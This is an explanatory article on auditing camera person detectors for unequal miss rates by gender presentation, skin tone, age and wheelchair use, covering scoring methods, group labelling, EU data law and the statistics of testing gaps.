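# Do person-detection cameras work equally well for everyone? Audits by gender presentation, skin tone and mobility aid

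## How a camera system finds a person, and how it misses one

Person detection means finding each human body in a camera image and marking where it is. The software does not identify anyone. It outputs a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "person" and a score for that label. Other software then uses the list, for example to brake a car or steer a robot around someone.

Detectors of this kind are widely used. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper for a recent detector in the popular YOLO family, lists autonomous driving, robotics and surveillance among the applications. Work on traffic safety and planning also increasingly relies on detecting road users in images, according to *MicroVision* (2026), which introduces a set of labelled street images. Some uses are still at the research stage, such as applying detection to heat-camera images at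 traffic lights (*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, 2025).

Every detector misses some people. An audit compares a system's errors between groups to find out whether it misses some groups, such as women, people with dark skin or wheelchair users, more often than others. Readers need to know what counts as a miss to understand an audit, and that depends on how the detector works and how its testers score it.

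### From pixels to boxes

An image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable values, processes the grid in two parts. The first part, called the backbone, turns the pixels into coarser grids of features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures and, deeper in the network, to shapes such as a leg. The last part, called the head, predicts a bounding box (the rectangle around a possible object) at every position on those coarser grids. It also gives each box a score for every class the network can detect, such as "person", "car" or "bicycle". The highest class score is the box's confidence.

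This produces far more boxes than there are people. One version of YOLO26 outputs 8,400 candidate boxes for every image, even one of an empty road, so two clean-up steps follow.

One step discards every box whose confidence falls below the confidence threshold, a fixed value that the system's builder chooses. The other step removes duplicates, since a single pedestrian usually produces high scores at many neighbouring positions. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. In a crowd, two people can stand so close that their boxes overlap heavily, and the method then deletes one of the boxes even though the network had found both people. The default version of YOLO26 skips this step. Its training pushes it towards a single box per object, and it returns at most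 300 boxes per image. Jocher and colleagues report that non-maximum suppression is typically still slightly more accurate.

The remaining boxes go to the rest of the machine. In a car, they often go to software that combines them with readings from radar or lidar (a laser range sensor).

Detectors differ in design, and the differences matter when interpreting the audits. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of eight detectors, distinguishes one-stage designs such as YOLO, which do everything in a single pass, from two-stage designs, which first propose regions and then classify each one. Two-stage designs are slower and generally more accurate. The paper also separates general object detectors from pedestrian-specific ones, which use extra information about people, such as which part of a half-hidden body is visible. It tested four general and four pedestrian-specific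 models, all of which anyone can download. Results on such models are evidence about the technology in general, but only indirect evidence about the software in any particular car.

### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, people first draw and label a box around every person in a collection of images. These labelled boxes are the ground truth, the correct answers against which the detector's output is compared. A detector's boxes never match the hand-drawn ones exactly, so testers need a rule for how closely the boxes must match.

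The rule is the overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. The usual pass mark is 0.5. A box of exactly the right size can sit a third of its width too far to the left and still reach 0.5. If it is off by half its width, it scores 0.33 and fails, although a human viewer would probably say that the detector had noticed the person.

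*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a common matching procedure. The scoring program takes the detector's boxes from most to least confident and pairs each with the ground-truth box it overlaps most, provided the overlap score is at least 0.5. An unpaired detector box counts as a false detection, and an unpaired ground-truth box counts as a missed person. The miss rate is the number of missed people divided by the number of people in the ground truth.

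Suppose the ground truth contains 200 pedestrians and the detector finds 170. It has missed 30, so the miss rate is 30/200, or 15%. It also draws 40 boxes where nobody is standing, which don't affect the miss rate. If the builder then raises the confidence threshold without changing the network, the detector might lose another 20 real people, who had weak scores, along with 30 of the false boxes. The miss rate would then be 25%, with only 10 false detections.

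The threshold can greatly change how many people a detector misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran several detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians in European street images. A detector called ALFNet missed 7% of them with no threshold and 61% at a threshold of 0.75. Over the same range, the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage design, rose from 1% to 11%. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and the same threshold can have quite different effects on two detectors.

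Because of this trade-off, developers usually report summary measures that cover many thresholds. The most common is average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct (170 of 210 in the example, about 81%), and recall is the share of people found (170 of 200, or 85%). As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision tends to fall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The standard figure is the mean of this area over all object classes and, on the widely used COCO benchmark of everyday photographs, over ten pass marks for overlap from 0.5 to 0.95 (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, *TIDE*, 2020). The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 on this measure. These scores are not the percentage of people found, because they combine people with all the other object classes and penalise boxes that are only roughly in place.

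For pedestrians, researchers often prefer the log-average miss rate, as *SecMLOps* (2026), a paper on securing machine-learning systems, notes. It averages the miss rate over nine settings, from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. This is closer to what a road user cares about, but the usual version leaves some people out. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that the standard "reasonable" test on CityPersons, a collection of mostly German street images, skips anyone less than 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible. In one of their examples, the skipped person is standing directly in front of the car. They also object that the measure gives a missed pedestrian in a distant crowd the same weight as one a few metres from the bumper. Both points also apply to the plain miss rate when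 testers compute it on the same selection of people.

An audit can split misses by group, because each missed person is in the ground truth and a labeller can describe them. A false detection, such as a box drawn around a lamp post, contains no person to assign to a group, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues compare groups only by the people a detector found or failed to find.

### Three errors inside one miss rate

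A person can be counted as missed in three ways, and the usual miss rate adds them together. Bolya and colleagues define each in terms of the overlap score.

- The person is not found: no box of any class comes near enough to account for them.
- The person is found with a badly placed box: the label is right, but the overlap with the ground truth lies between 0.1 and 0.5. A box that stops at the waist covers about half the body and lands close to the pass mark.
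- The person is found but called something else: the overlap is 0.5 or better, and the label reads "bicycle", "car" or some other object.

Their full list also includes boxes that are both misplaced and mislabelled, duplicates of a correct detection, and boxes drawn on plain background.

These errors can have different consequences. Bolya and colleagues compare a robot hand, for which a slightly misplaced box can ruin the grip, with tumour detection, where finding the tumour matters more than outlining it exactly. For a vehicle, a badly placed box still puts an obstacle on the map, but a person with no box is absent from it unless another sensor picks them up. A difference in miss rates between two groups could therefore come from people who got no box or from boxes that are a little too short, and readers cannot tell which if an audit reports only the total.

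Whether a label is correct also depends on the dataset. Some datasets label both pedestrians and e-scooter riders as "person", as *MicroVision* notes, while others label them separately. If a detector labels a rider as a pedestrian, that counts as an error only in datasets that separate the two.

The type of error also doesn't reveal its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, found that the errors TIDE labels as bad placement come mainly from the classifying part of the network. This can happen when the network computes a well-placed box but scores it too low, so the clean-up removes that box and keeps a worse-placed neighbour.

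### Bodies, faces and identities

Much of the public discussion of bias in computer vision concerns faces, and it often uses "facial recognition" to mean several different tasks. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, distinguishes these tasks by their purpose. Face detection is used to find whether and where a face appears in an image. Attribute classification is used to label the face, for instance with a gender or an age. Face recognition is used to identify whose face it is, either by checking a claimed identity (as when a phone unlocks) or by searching a stored gallery of known people.

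Like face detection, person detection only locates its target. But the target is the whole body, which may be facing away from the camera or so far off that the face covers only a few pixels.

The best-known result in the field comes from attribute classification. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, labelled faces as male or female, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

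Those numbers can't be carried over to cameras that look for bodies. An error in that test meant giving a face the wrong gender label, so 34.7% is not a miss rate. A system can detect every woman in a street without being able to tell that any of them is a woman. The test also used official portraits with a fairly fixed pose and steady light, in which the box around the face averaged 141 pixels, while the standard pedestrian test counts whole bodies as small as 50 pixels tall. The software, too, was built and trained for another purpose. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that further work would have to show whether such gaps persist in other tasks involving images of people.

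One mechanism they discuss could plausibly affect body detection too. Default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and a badly exposed image has lost information before any network processes it. But clothes cover most of a pedestrian's skin, and a test on portraits can't show how much exposure matters on a street. Finding out requires tests of body detection, and the results could be better or worse than those for faces.

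### Why rare appearances are harder

The network learns to detect people from labelled images, not from written rules about what a person looks like. For each of many thousands of images, it predicts boxes, a formula measures how far these are from the labelled boxes, and the training program slightly adjusts the network's values to reduce the difference. The more often a type of appearance occurs in the images, the more it influences those values, so one that occurs in only a few images has hardly any effect.

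Some appearances are very rare in driving datasets. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) had annotators describe more than 90,000 people in six well-known datasets. The annotated sample contained no wheelchair users in two of the datasets, and in the other four they made up between 0.04% and 0.09% of the people. Children made up between 0.3% and 2.7%. People with dark skin made up from under 1% to 18%, with the highest shares in the two datasets recorded at least partly in the United States. In some datasets, however, the annotators could not judge skin tone for a third or more of the people.

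Objects that are rare in a dataset can go untested, as wheelchairs do in nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. Its most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as its rarest, according to *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving*, counted 18 wheelchairs in it, against 10,690 adults. The standard detection task on nuScenes ignores the wheelchair class. All 18 wheelchairs are in the training portion, so a developer who follows the official split has no labelled wheelchairs in the validation portion to test on. Liu and colleagues were trying to detect rare objects, but even they dropped wheelchairs because 18 were too few for a test.

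Many other driving datasets do not allow this count. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of mobility-aid users, notes that they have a single class for pedestrians and do not record who uses a mobility aid. The few examples of mobility-aid users that exist also have to cover a lot of variety, since wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and general look. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found that existing mobility-aid datasets record only the presence of a wheelchair, not its type.

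Scarcity in training data makes a higher miss rate likely but doesn't prove it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues counted people in datasets but did not run a detector on them. A wheelchair user's head and shoulders look much like anyone else's, and a network may detect the person from those alone. More data also doesn't fix a problem in the detector's design. Jocher and colleagues explain that the training procedure in earlier YOLO detectors could skip objects smaller than the spacing of the network's finest grid. Very small figures that were skipped contributed nothing to training, however many the images contained. YOLO26 changed the procedure to include them.

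## How audits decide who belongs to which group

To compare miss rates between groups, an audit needs a group label for every person in the ground truth. Street images come without these labels because nobody asked the passers-by about their gender or any disability. Auditors can either have labellers look at each person and guess, or photograph recruited people who describe themselves.

In audits that use street images, labellers mostly guess which group each person belongs to. For *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, an early audit of pedestrian detectors, Brandão (2019) worked alone, labelling each person in a set of urban photographs as "male" or "female" and "child" or "adult". Guessing works on any existing image, so an auditor can use the kind of scene a detector will face, but a labeller can only judge what is visible.

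Self-reports can include things a camera doesn't show, such as a person's gender identity. To get them, an auditor has to recruit consenting volunteers, as was done for two image collections, Casual Conversations and FHIBE. The volunteers know they are being photographed, and the images may look little like ordinary street scenes, such as a wet street at dusk.

Audits by perceived gender also measure the risk to people who look feminine to a labeller, while audits by self-reported gender measure the risk to women. Suppose a detector often misses people in long skirts. Labellers will call nearly everyone in a skirt female, and they may call some short-haired women in trousers male. The group labelled female then has a larger share of people in skirts than women in general do, so the gap by perceived gender is larger than the gap by self-reported gender.

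### What agreement between labellers shows

A labeller looking at a street image must judge gender from little more than clothes, hair, build and posture. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018), a critique of software that assigns genders to photographs, cites sociological research finding that people in daily life judge each other's gender from posture, dress and voice, and afterwards justify the judgement by physical features. A "male" or "female" label in an audit therefore records perceived gender presentation, meaning how masculine or feminine someone looks to the labeller. Brandão calls such labels "annotator-ascribed".

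When two people label the same images independently, auditors usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each call half the pedestrians male and half female, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare groups. Two labellers who each tag a random 2% of people as children would agree about 96% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

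Li and colleagues used two labellers and only two gender labels, and reported kappas between 0.80 and 0.87 for gender across their four sets of images. By a common convention, kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher ones as "almost perfect". Since the images contained similar numbers of men and women, a kappa of 0.80 means that the labellers disagreed about roughly one pedestrian in ten. An arbitrator then helped them settle on one label. Brandão's audit had a single labeller, so agreement could not be measured.

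Labellers can agree and still be wrong. Two labellers who share the same assumptions will both call a long-haired man female, and their agreement will raise kappa. Other consistency checks have the same weakness. In *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), one person labelled the perceived sex and ethnicity of faces in over 16,000 photographs, and a simple classifier could mostly predict each label from the labels of similar-looking faces. This is good evidence that the labeller was consistent, but checking whether the labels are correct would require self-reports from the people photographed.

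Wrong labels can widen or shrink the measured gap, depending on who is mislabelled. Suppose a detector misses 10% of men and 14% of women, the two groups are the same size, and a random 5% of each is mislabelled. The measured rates become 10.2% and 13.8%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.6. Random errors of this size are a minor problem. It would be worse if labellers tended to call any dark, blurry figure male. Those figures are also the hardest to detect, so many missed women would be counted as men, which could hide a real gap.

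### The dispute over binary gender labels

Keyes objects to the two labels themselves, and examines whether 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017, assume that there are only two genders, that a person's gender never changes, and that it can be read from the body. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical. Keyes argues that such research in effect ignores the existence of transgender people, and that systems designed without them force them to fight for inclusion, for example in medical care or access to bathrooms.

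In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues examine how the image databases behind facial analysis define race and gender. They place these categories in a long political history of classification, from the passport to social media, and argue that the available data determine what the technology can do. Similarly, an audit can't detect a higher miss rate for nonbinary people, however large, if its test set has only "male" and "female" labels.

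Both papers are mainly about software that analyses faces, whereas a person detector assigns no gender, and the auditor does so only to compare miss rates. Researchers who use the labels this way generally concede much of the objection. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), which uses a gender classifier to find visual cues that correlate with gender labels, acknowledges that its setup legitimises a binary view of gender. It defends the classifier only as a way to study bias and rejects automatic gender recognition in practice. Brandão also admits that using two labels could spread a wrong idea of gender, but argues that the results still matter because they point to possible differences in physical safety.

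The reply works for a limited claim. A detector receives only pixels, so it can respond to someone's hair or coat but not to their identity. If it more often misses people who look feminine, those people are at greater risk whatever their gender, and labelling appearance is the right way to find that out. The reply does not justify reporting the result as a finding about women, or using only two labels. An auditor could easily add an "unclear" option or a scale from masculine to feminine. Moussi and colleagues let their labeller answer "undetermined" but then removed the whole photograph. This avoids a forced guess, but it excludes people whose appearance is ambiguous from the test.

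### Skin tone

Two scales for skin tone are in common use. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the older one in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It now has six types, from skin that always burns and never tans (type I) to deeply pigmented skin that almost never burns (type VI). A doctor can ask a patient about sunburn, but a labeller working from a photograph can only judge visible colour, which is a different measurement. The scale began with types for white skin only, and it still makes few distinctions among darker skins.

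The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten colour samples ranging from very light to very dark. It is meant for matching by eye and has more steps at the dark end, so it suits image labelling better.

Audits often merge the steps of a skin tone scale into two groups. In their test of face-labelling products, Buolamwini and Gebru counted Fitzpatrick types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Li and colleagues used only two skin tone labels, "light" and "dark". After such a merger, the choice of scale matters mainly for people near the dividing line. If a detector has trouble only with the darkest skin, the average for the whole darker group will understate the problem.

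Neither scale accounts for lighting. Moussi and colleagues show two photographs of Barack Obama in which his skin tone looks different because of the light. Partly for this reason, they labelled perceived ethnicity instead, in four categories. They add that EU law protects racial or ethnic origin, not skin tone. Labelling ethnicity makes sense for a legal question but fits less well when the suspected cause is that cameras expose dark skin badly. Exposure depends on how much light the skin reflects, which varies widely among people of the same ethnicity.

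Skin tone is even harder to judge when the figure is small. A person's head is roughly an eighth of their height, so the face of a pedestrian 50 pixels tall is about six pixels high, and a streetlamp or image compression can easily change the colour of all of them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues' annotators worked with images of this kind and often could not judge skin tone. Blurring faces to protect privacy removes much of the remaining evidence. Skin tone is hardest to judge in dark images, which is also where one would expect any effect of exposure to be strongest.

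### Disability and mobility aids

Most street datasets have no disability label. Li and colleagues left disability out of their audit because they considered its visible signs too ambiguous to label consistently in images from vehicle cameras. This is true of disability in general, since deafness and many conditions that make a person walk slowly are invisible in a photograph. A wheelchair is much less ambiguous, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues' annotators did mark wheelchair users. Labelling the mobility aid is therefore more practical than labelling the disability, although labellers may still miss a thin cane seen from across a junction.

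The larger obstacle is that wheelchair users are rare in driving datasets. If they make up 0.05% of the people, an auditor would have to look through about two million pedestrians to find 1,000 of them. Some researchers therefore stage scenes for datasets such as PMMA, in which volunteers sit in wheelchairs or walk with crutches in front of the camera. The researchers then know exactly who is using which aid, can film as many images as they need, and can ask everyone for consent.

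Staging makes footage less realistic. A volunteer who doesn't normally use a wheelchair may sit and push differently from someone who has used one for years, and a borrowed standard chair differs from one fitted to its owner. Volunteers without disabilities also can't represent people whose bodies look different, such as someone with an amputated leg. Filming a few volunteers for an hour produces thousands of images, but they all show the same few people, so the results generalize to wheelchair users less well than the number of images suggests. A low miss rate on such data shows that a detector can find a typical body in a typical wheelchair, but real users could be harder to detect.

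### Whom the filters leave out

Before labelling anyone, most auditors exclude the people who are hardest to see. Li and colleagues kept only pedestrians within the standard "reasonable" limits on height and visibility, since labellers can judge these pedestrians with confidence. Brandão used a similar filter to help separate an effect of age or gender from an effect of size, since small figures are hard to detect whoever they are. The excluded people still appear in the images, so the scoring program does not penalize the detector for either finding or missing them.

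Moussi and colleagues warn that, without filtering, a group whose photographs were mostly blurry would have a higher miss rate for a reason unrelated to its members. They therefore removed every photograph containing a very blurred, almost fully hidden or tiny face, using cut-offs they acknowledge are arbitrary. After they also removed images with uncertain labels, about half of the original collection was left.

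But the difficult cases matter for safety, and a size filter can also affect groups differently. A person's height in pixels depends on their real height and their distance from the camera. If a standing adult of 1.70 metres falls below the 50-pixel limit at 60 metres, a wheelchair user whose head is 1.30 metres above the ground does so at about 46 metres. Between those distances, the audit would include the standing adult and exclude the wheelchair user. Low obstacles such as parked cars also hide more of a seated person or a child than of a standing adult. Controlling for how large people appear therefore removes part of the disadvantage of being short from the audit's results.

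Labelling also excludes some people from the comparison. Li and colleagues had age labels for 20,115 people but gender labels for only 16,070, presumably because the labellers could not always tell. In the European night-time images, 39% of the people with an age label had no gender label. These people seem to have been much harder to detect. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate for people with a gender label was about 21%. If all of them also had an age label, the miss rate for people with only an age label, calculated from the published figures, was about 38%. The audit therefore measured the gender gap among the more visible pedestrians, and nobody knows whether it is larger or smaller among the others.

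### Consent and the law

Better labels would require more information about people who never agreed to provide it. Brandão cites privacy as a barrier to collecting more balanced street images and notes that some countries may have special rules against photographing children.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, includes racial or ethnic origin and health, but not gender or age. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019) that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special-category data, but that the stricter rules apply once someone processes the footage to deduce such data. An auditor who labels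 wheelchair users to study disability may therefore need a legal ground that the camera's owner did not need.

The EU's AI Act offers one such ground for bias testing. The allowance originally covered only providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) of systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since late July 2026, replaced it with a new Article 4a. Deployers (the organisations that use a system) and providers of other AI systems may now also process special-category data to detect and correct bias. The article does not require these newly included groups to test for bias.

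Article 4a still sets strict conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary, a limit that EU privacy regulators asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep, the National Law Review reported. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The organisation must secure the data, give no other party access, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The access and deletion rules fit poorly with normal research practice. Li and colleagues published their labels so that others could check and reuse them, but a company relying on Article 4a could not share its special-category data with an outside auditor.

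The allowance covers only providers and deployers, so a university group that audits someone else's detector needs another basis, such as explicit consent, which it can't get from passers-by. As the law is worded, the allowance also does not seem to cover a high-risk pedestrian detector in a car. Section B of the Act's first annex includes the EU's rules for approving motor vehicles, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products under Section B. Article 4a is not one of them.

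These rules may change again. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for a separate data protection reform that would make more personal data available for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). The agreement did not itself change the law.

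## How a gap in detection is calculated and tested

Once every person in the ground truth has a group label, an auditor can compare miss rates. The scoring program first matches the detector's boxes to all the people in the images, whatever their group. If it matched each group separately, it could credit a woman with the box drawn around the man next to her. The auditor then counts the found and missed people in each group:

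miss rate of a group = missed people in the group / all people in the group

gap = miss rate of group A − miss rate of group B

Suppose a detector misses 90 of 500 women and 240 of 2,000 men. The miss rates are 18% for women and 12% for men, so the gap is 6 percentage points.

Many papers call this the equal opportunity difference, after a fairness criterion under which everyone who should get a positive result (here, being detected) is equally likely to get it. The sign varies between papers. Li and colleagues get a negative number when the detector misses more women than men, while Khoshkdahan and colleagues get a positive number when it misses more of the smaller group.

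With more than two groups, such as the ten steps of the Monk skin tone scale, there are many possible gaps. Auditors can report the largest difference between any two groups, but this difference grows with the number of groups even if the detector works equally well for all of them, because some group will score low by chance. Moussi and colleagues instead measure gaps from the average recall of all the groups.

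### Percent and percentage points

In the example, women's miss rate (18%) is 6 percentage points higher than men's (12%), which makes it 50% higher in relative terms. Papers in this field often confuse the two measures. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the proportion of undetected children is "20.14% higher" than that of adults. Their detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults on average, so the gap is 20.14 percentage points and the children's rate is 85% higher. If it were only 20.14% higher, the detectors would have missed 28.5% of children.

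Brandão recorded miss rates as fractions and described a difference of 0.04 as "0.04 percentage points", when it is 4 percentage points.

Differences and ratios are both useful, but they can rank detectors differently. Brandão grouped older detectors by the type of classifier they used. For one type, the average gap between children and adults was 7 points and the average ratio was 1.21. For another, the gap was only 3 points but the ratio was 1.29. A city can use the difference to estimate how many more people per hundred a system will miss, while the ratio shows how much a person's own risk goes up.

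### False detections and ignore regions

A false detection contains no person, so it belongs to no group. An auditor could assign it to the people elsewhere in the image, but they may belong to several groups. Li and colleagues labelled only clearly visible pedestrians, so a box that matched no labelled person might still have contained an unlabelled one.

Average precision is risky for comparing groups of different sizes because it counts false detections. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 400 people in one group and 90% of the 100 people in another, and also draws 40 false boxes. If all 40 count against each group, precision is 90% for the larger group (360 of 400 boxes) and 69% for the smaller one (90 of 130), although the detector finds both equally well. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared average precision for 387 lighter-skinned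 and 100 darker-skinned people in American driving images. This effect could have lowered the darker-skinned group's scores, but it was probably small, since the two groups scored almost the same at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tried two ways to assign false detections to a group. In a driving simulator, they used only one type of pedestrian in each run, so every false detection in that run could count against that type. With real photographs, they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone label. The detector had found lighter-skinned people more reliably in the full set of photographs, but it did better on darker-skinned people in the selected images. This reversal also appeared in recall, which doesn't use false detections, so it must come from which images they kept.

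Standard benchmark software can score one group at a time with ignore regions. To get the miss rate for women, Brandão marked every man as "ignore", so finding or missing a man did not affect the detector's score. Deleting the men from the ground truth would be a mistake, because every correct box around a man would then count as a false detection. Thresholds for the log-average miss rate depend on the number of false detections per image, so women would be scored at much stricter thresholds. Ignore regions are lenient, however. Under the rules of *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), the source of several street audits' images, a stray box that lies mostly inside an ignored region is not penalized.

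### Thresholds, pooling and averages

The same detector and images can produce very different gaps at different confidence thresholds. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared pedestrians standing with their legs together and pedestrians with their legs apart or bent. For a detector called F2DNet, the gap was 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8 points at 0.75. A gap can also change direction. With no threshold, one version of YOLOv12 missed people facing the camera more often than people seen from the side, by 0.3 points, but at 0.75 it missed people seen from the side more often, by 3.4 points.

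If the threshold is so low that the detector finds nearly everyone, or so high that it finds almost nobody, there is little room for a gap. An audit should therefore use the threshold of the real system, or report results at several. For cases where the real threshold is unknown, Feifel and colleagues calculate the log-average miss rate for a chosen subset of people, but set its thresholds using the false detections in the whole test set, so those detections don't need to be assigned to a group. The gap also depends on how closely a detection must overlap the labelled person to count as correct. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) found larger gaps at stricter overlap requirements in *FACET*, a labelled collection of 32,000 photographs.

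Pooling images from different conditions can hide a gap. In Li and colleagues' audit, the average gap between women and men was 0.09 points by day and 3.37 points at night, but 1.19 points across all images. Most of the images were taken during the day, so the pooled figure describes neither condition well.

Pooling results from day and night images can also create a gap. Suppose a detector misses 10% of everyone by day and 40% of everyone at night. If 20% of the women but only 10% of the men appear in night images, the pooled miss rates are 16% and 13%, a gap of 3 points even though the detector misses women and men at the same rate in each condition. In Li and colleagues' data, the published rates imply that about 22% of the women and 19% of the men were in night images. That difference accounts for roughly 0.4 points of the 1.19-point gap.

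Averaging over detectors can also hide gaps. Li and colleagues found an average skin tone gap of 0.44 points over eight detectors, but RetinaNet missed light-skinned people more often, by 3.90 points, and CSP missed dark-skinned people more often, by 3.39 points. A car normally runs one detector, so a near-zero average is a poor guide to the risk from that car.

### Could the gap be chance?

Even if a detector's true miss rates are the same for two groups, the measured rates will differ a little, because each test includes only some of the people the detector could meet. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the size of a typical chance difference:

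z = (m_A − m_B) / √[m(1 − m)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here m_A and m_B are the two groups' miss rates, m is the miss rate of both groups together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in each group. If the true rates were equal, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of tests, so auditors usually call a result outside that range statistically significant. In the first example (18% of 500 women and 12% of 2,000 men), z is about 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

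The test result depends on the miss rates as well as the gap between them. RetinaNet missed 8.33% of light-skinned people and 4.44% of dark-skinned people, which gives a z of about 3.7. CSP missed 61.38% of the same light-skinned people and 64.77% of the dark-skinned people. Its gap is nearly as large, but its z is only about 1.7 in absolute value, because chance differences are larger when miss rates are near 50%.

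A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no gap. Suppose an audit has 264 wheelchair users and 1,230 other pedestrians, and the detector misses about 20% of people. The typical difference due to chance is √[0.2 × 0.8 × (1/264 + 1/1,230)], or 2.7 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 5.3 points. If the audit measures a gap of 3 points, the true gap could plausibly be from about −2 to 8 points. If the true gap is 3 points, an audit of this size has only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference. Showing that a gap is small requires an equivalence test.

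Adding more pedestrians without wheelchairs would barely reduce the margin. Even with a million of them, the margin would be 4.8 points, because there would still be only 264 wheelchair users. To halve the margin, the auditor would need about four times as many people in both groups.

Wilson and colleagues did a similar calculation for their own audit, using a more cautious formula. With 100 darker-skinned people, their estimate of average precision for that group could be off by 17 points. They calculated that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. Seeing the same pattern in many models and in the larger training set gave them some confidence. But an unusual sample of 100 people can skew the results of every model tested on it.

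For the same reason, repeating a test doesn't necessarily reduce its margin of error. Wilson and colleagues trained each of their own models ten times and warned that the spread of the results reflects only randomness in training. Brandão's significance test treated 33 detection methods as the sample, although all were tested on the same 589 people, about 40 of them children. The test can show that the methods tend to do worse on those children, but it provides much weaker evidence about children in general.

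Running many tests also produces some significant results by chance. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors for gender gaps on four sets of images, which makes 32 tests. Even if no true gaps existed, one or two of those tests would be expected to come out significant.

### Why large samples need an effect size

In very large audits, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' audit included nearly 195,000 pedestrians. If half were in each group and the miss rate was about 20%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points would be significant. The test would show that the gap is probably real, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

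They therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of effect size that doesn't depend on the number of people:

h = 2 arcsin √m_A − 2 arcsin √m_B

The arcsine gives a difference more weight when miss rates are near 0% or 100%. By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap of 0.4 percentage points has an h of 0.01. RetinaNet and CSP have similar skin tone gaps in percentage points, but h is 0.16 for RetinaNet and 0.07 for CSP.

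These conventions come from general statistics, not road safety. If a detector misses 1% of one group and 2% of another, h is about 0.08, below the threshold for a "small" effect, even though the detector is twice as likely to miss people in the second group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues argue that even small biases matter when vehicles are used on a large scale. Reporting both miss rates alongside h lets readers judge how much the gap matters.

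### People in the same image

The z-test assumes that each person's result is independent of the others. But people in the same image share its light, blur and background, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Consecutive frames of one person are even more alike.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, describes a correction for the same problem in groups of related exam questions. Here, each person gets a score, such as 1 if missed and 0 if found. For every pair of people in the same cluster (an image or a video), the correction multiplies the differences between their scores and the average. When people in a cluster tend to be missed together, these products are mostly positive and the margin of error grows. If the results within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as only one observation.

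A simpler formula estimates the effect of clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of observations in each cluster and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the 264 wheelchair users in the earlier example are 22 volunteers, each filmed in 12 frames, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 6.5, so the 264 observations carry as much information as about 41 independent ones. The margin on the gap rises from about 5 points to more than 12, even if all the other pedestrians are different people.

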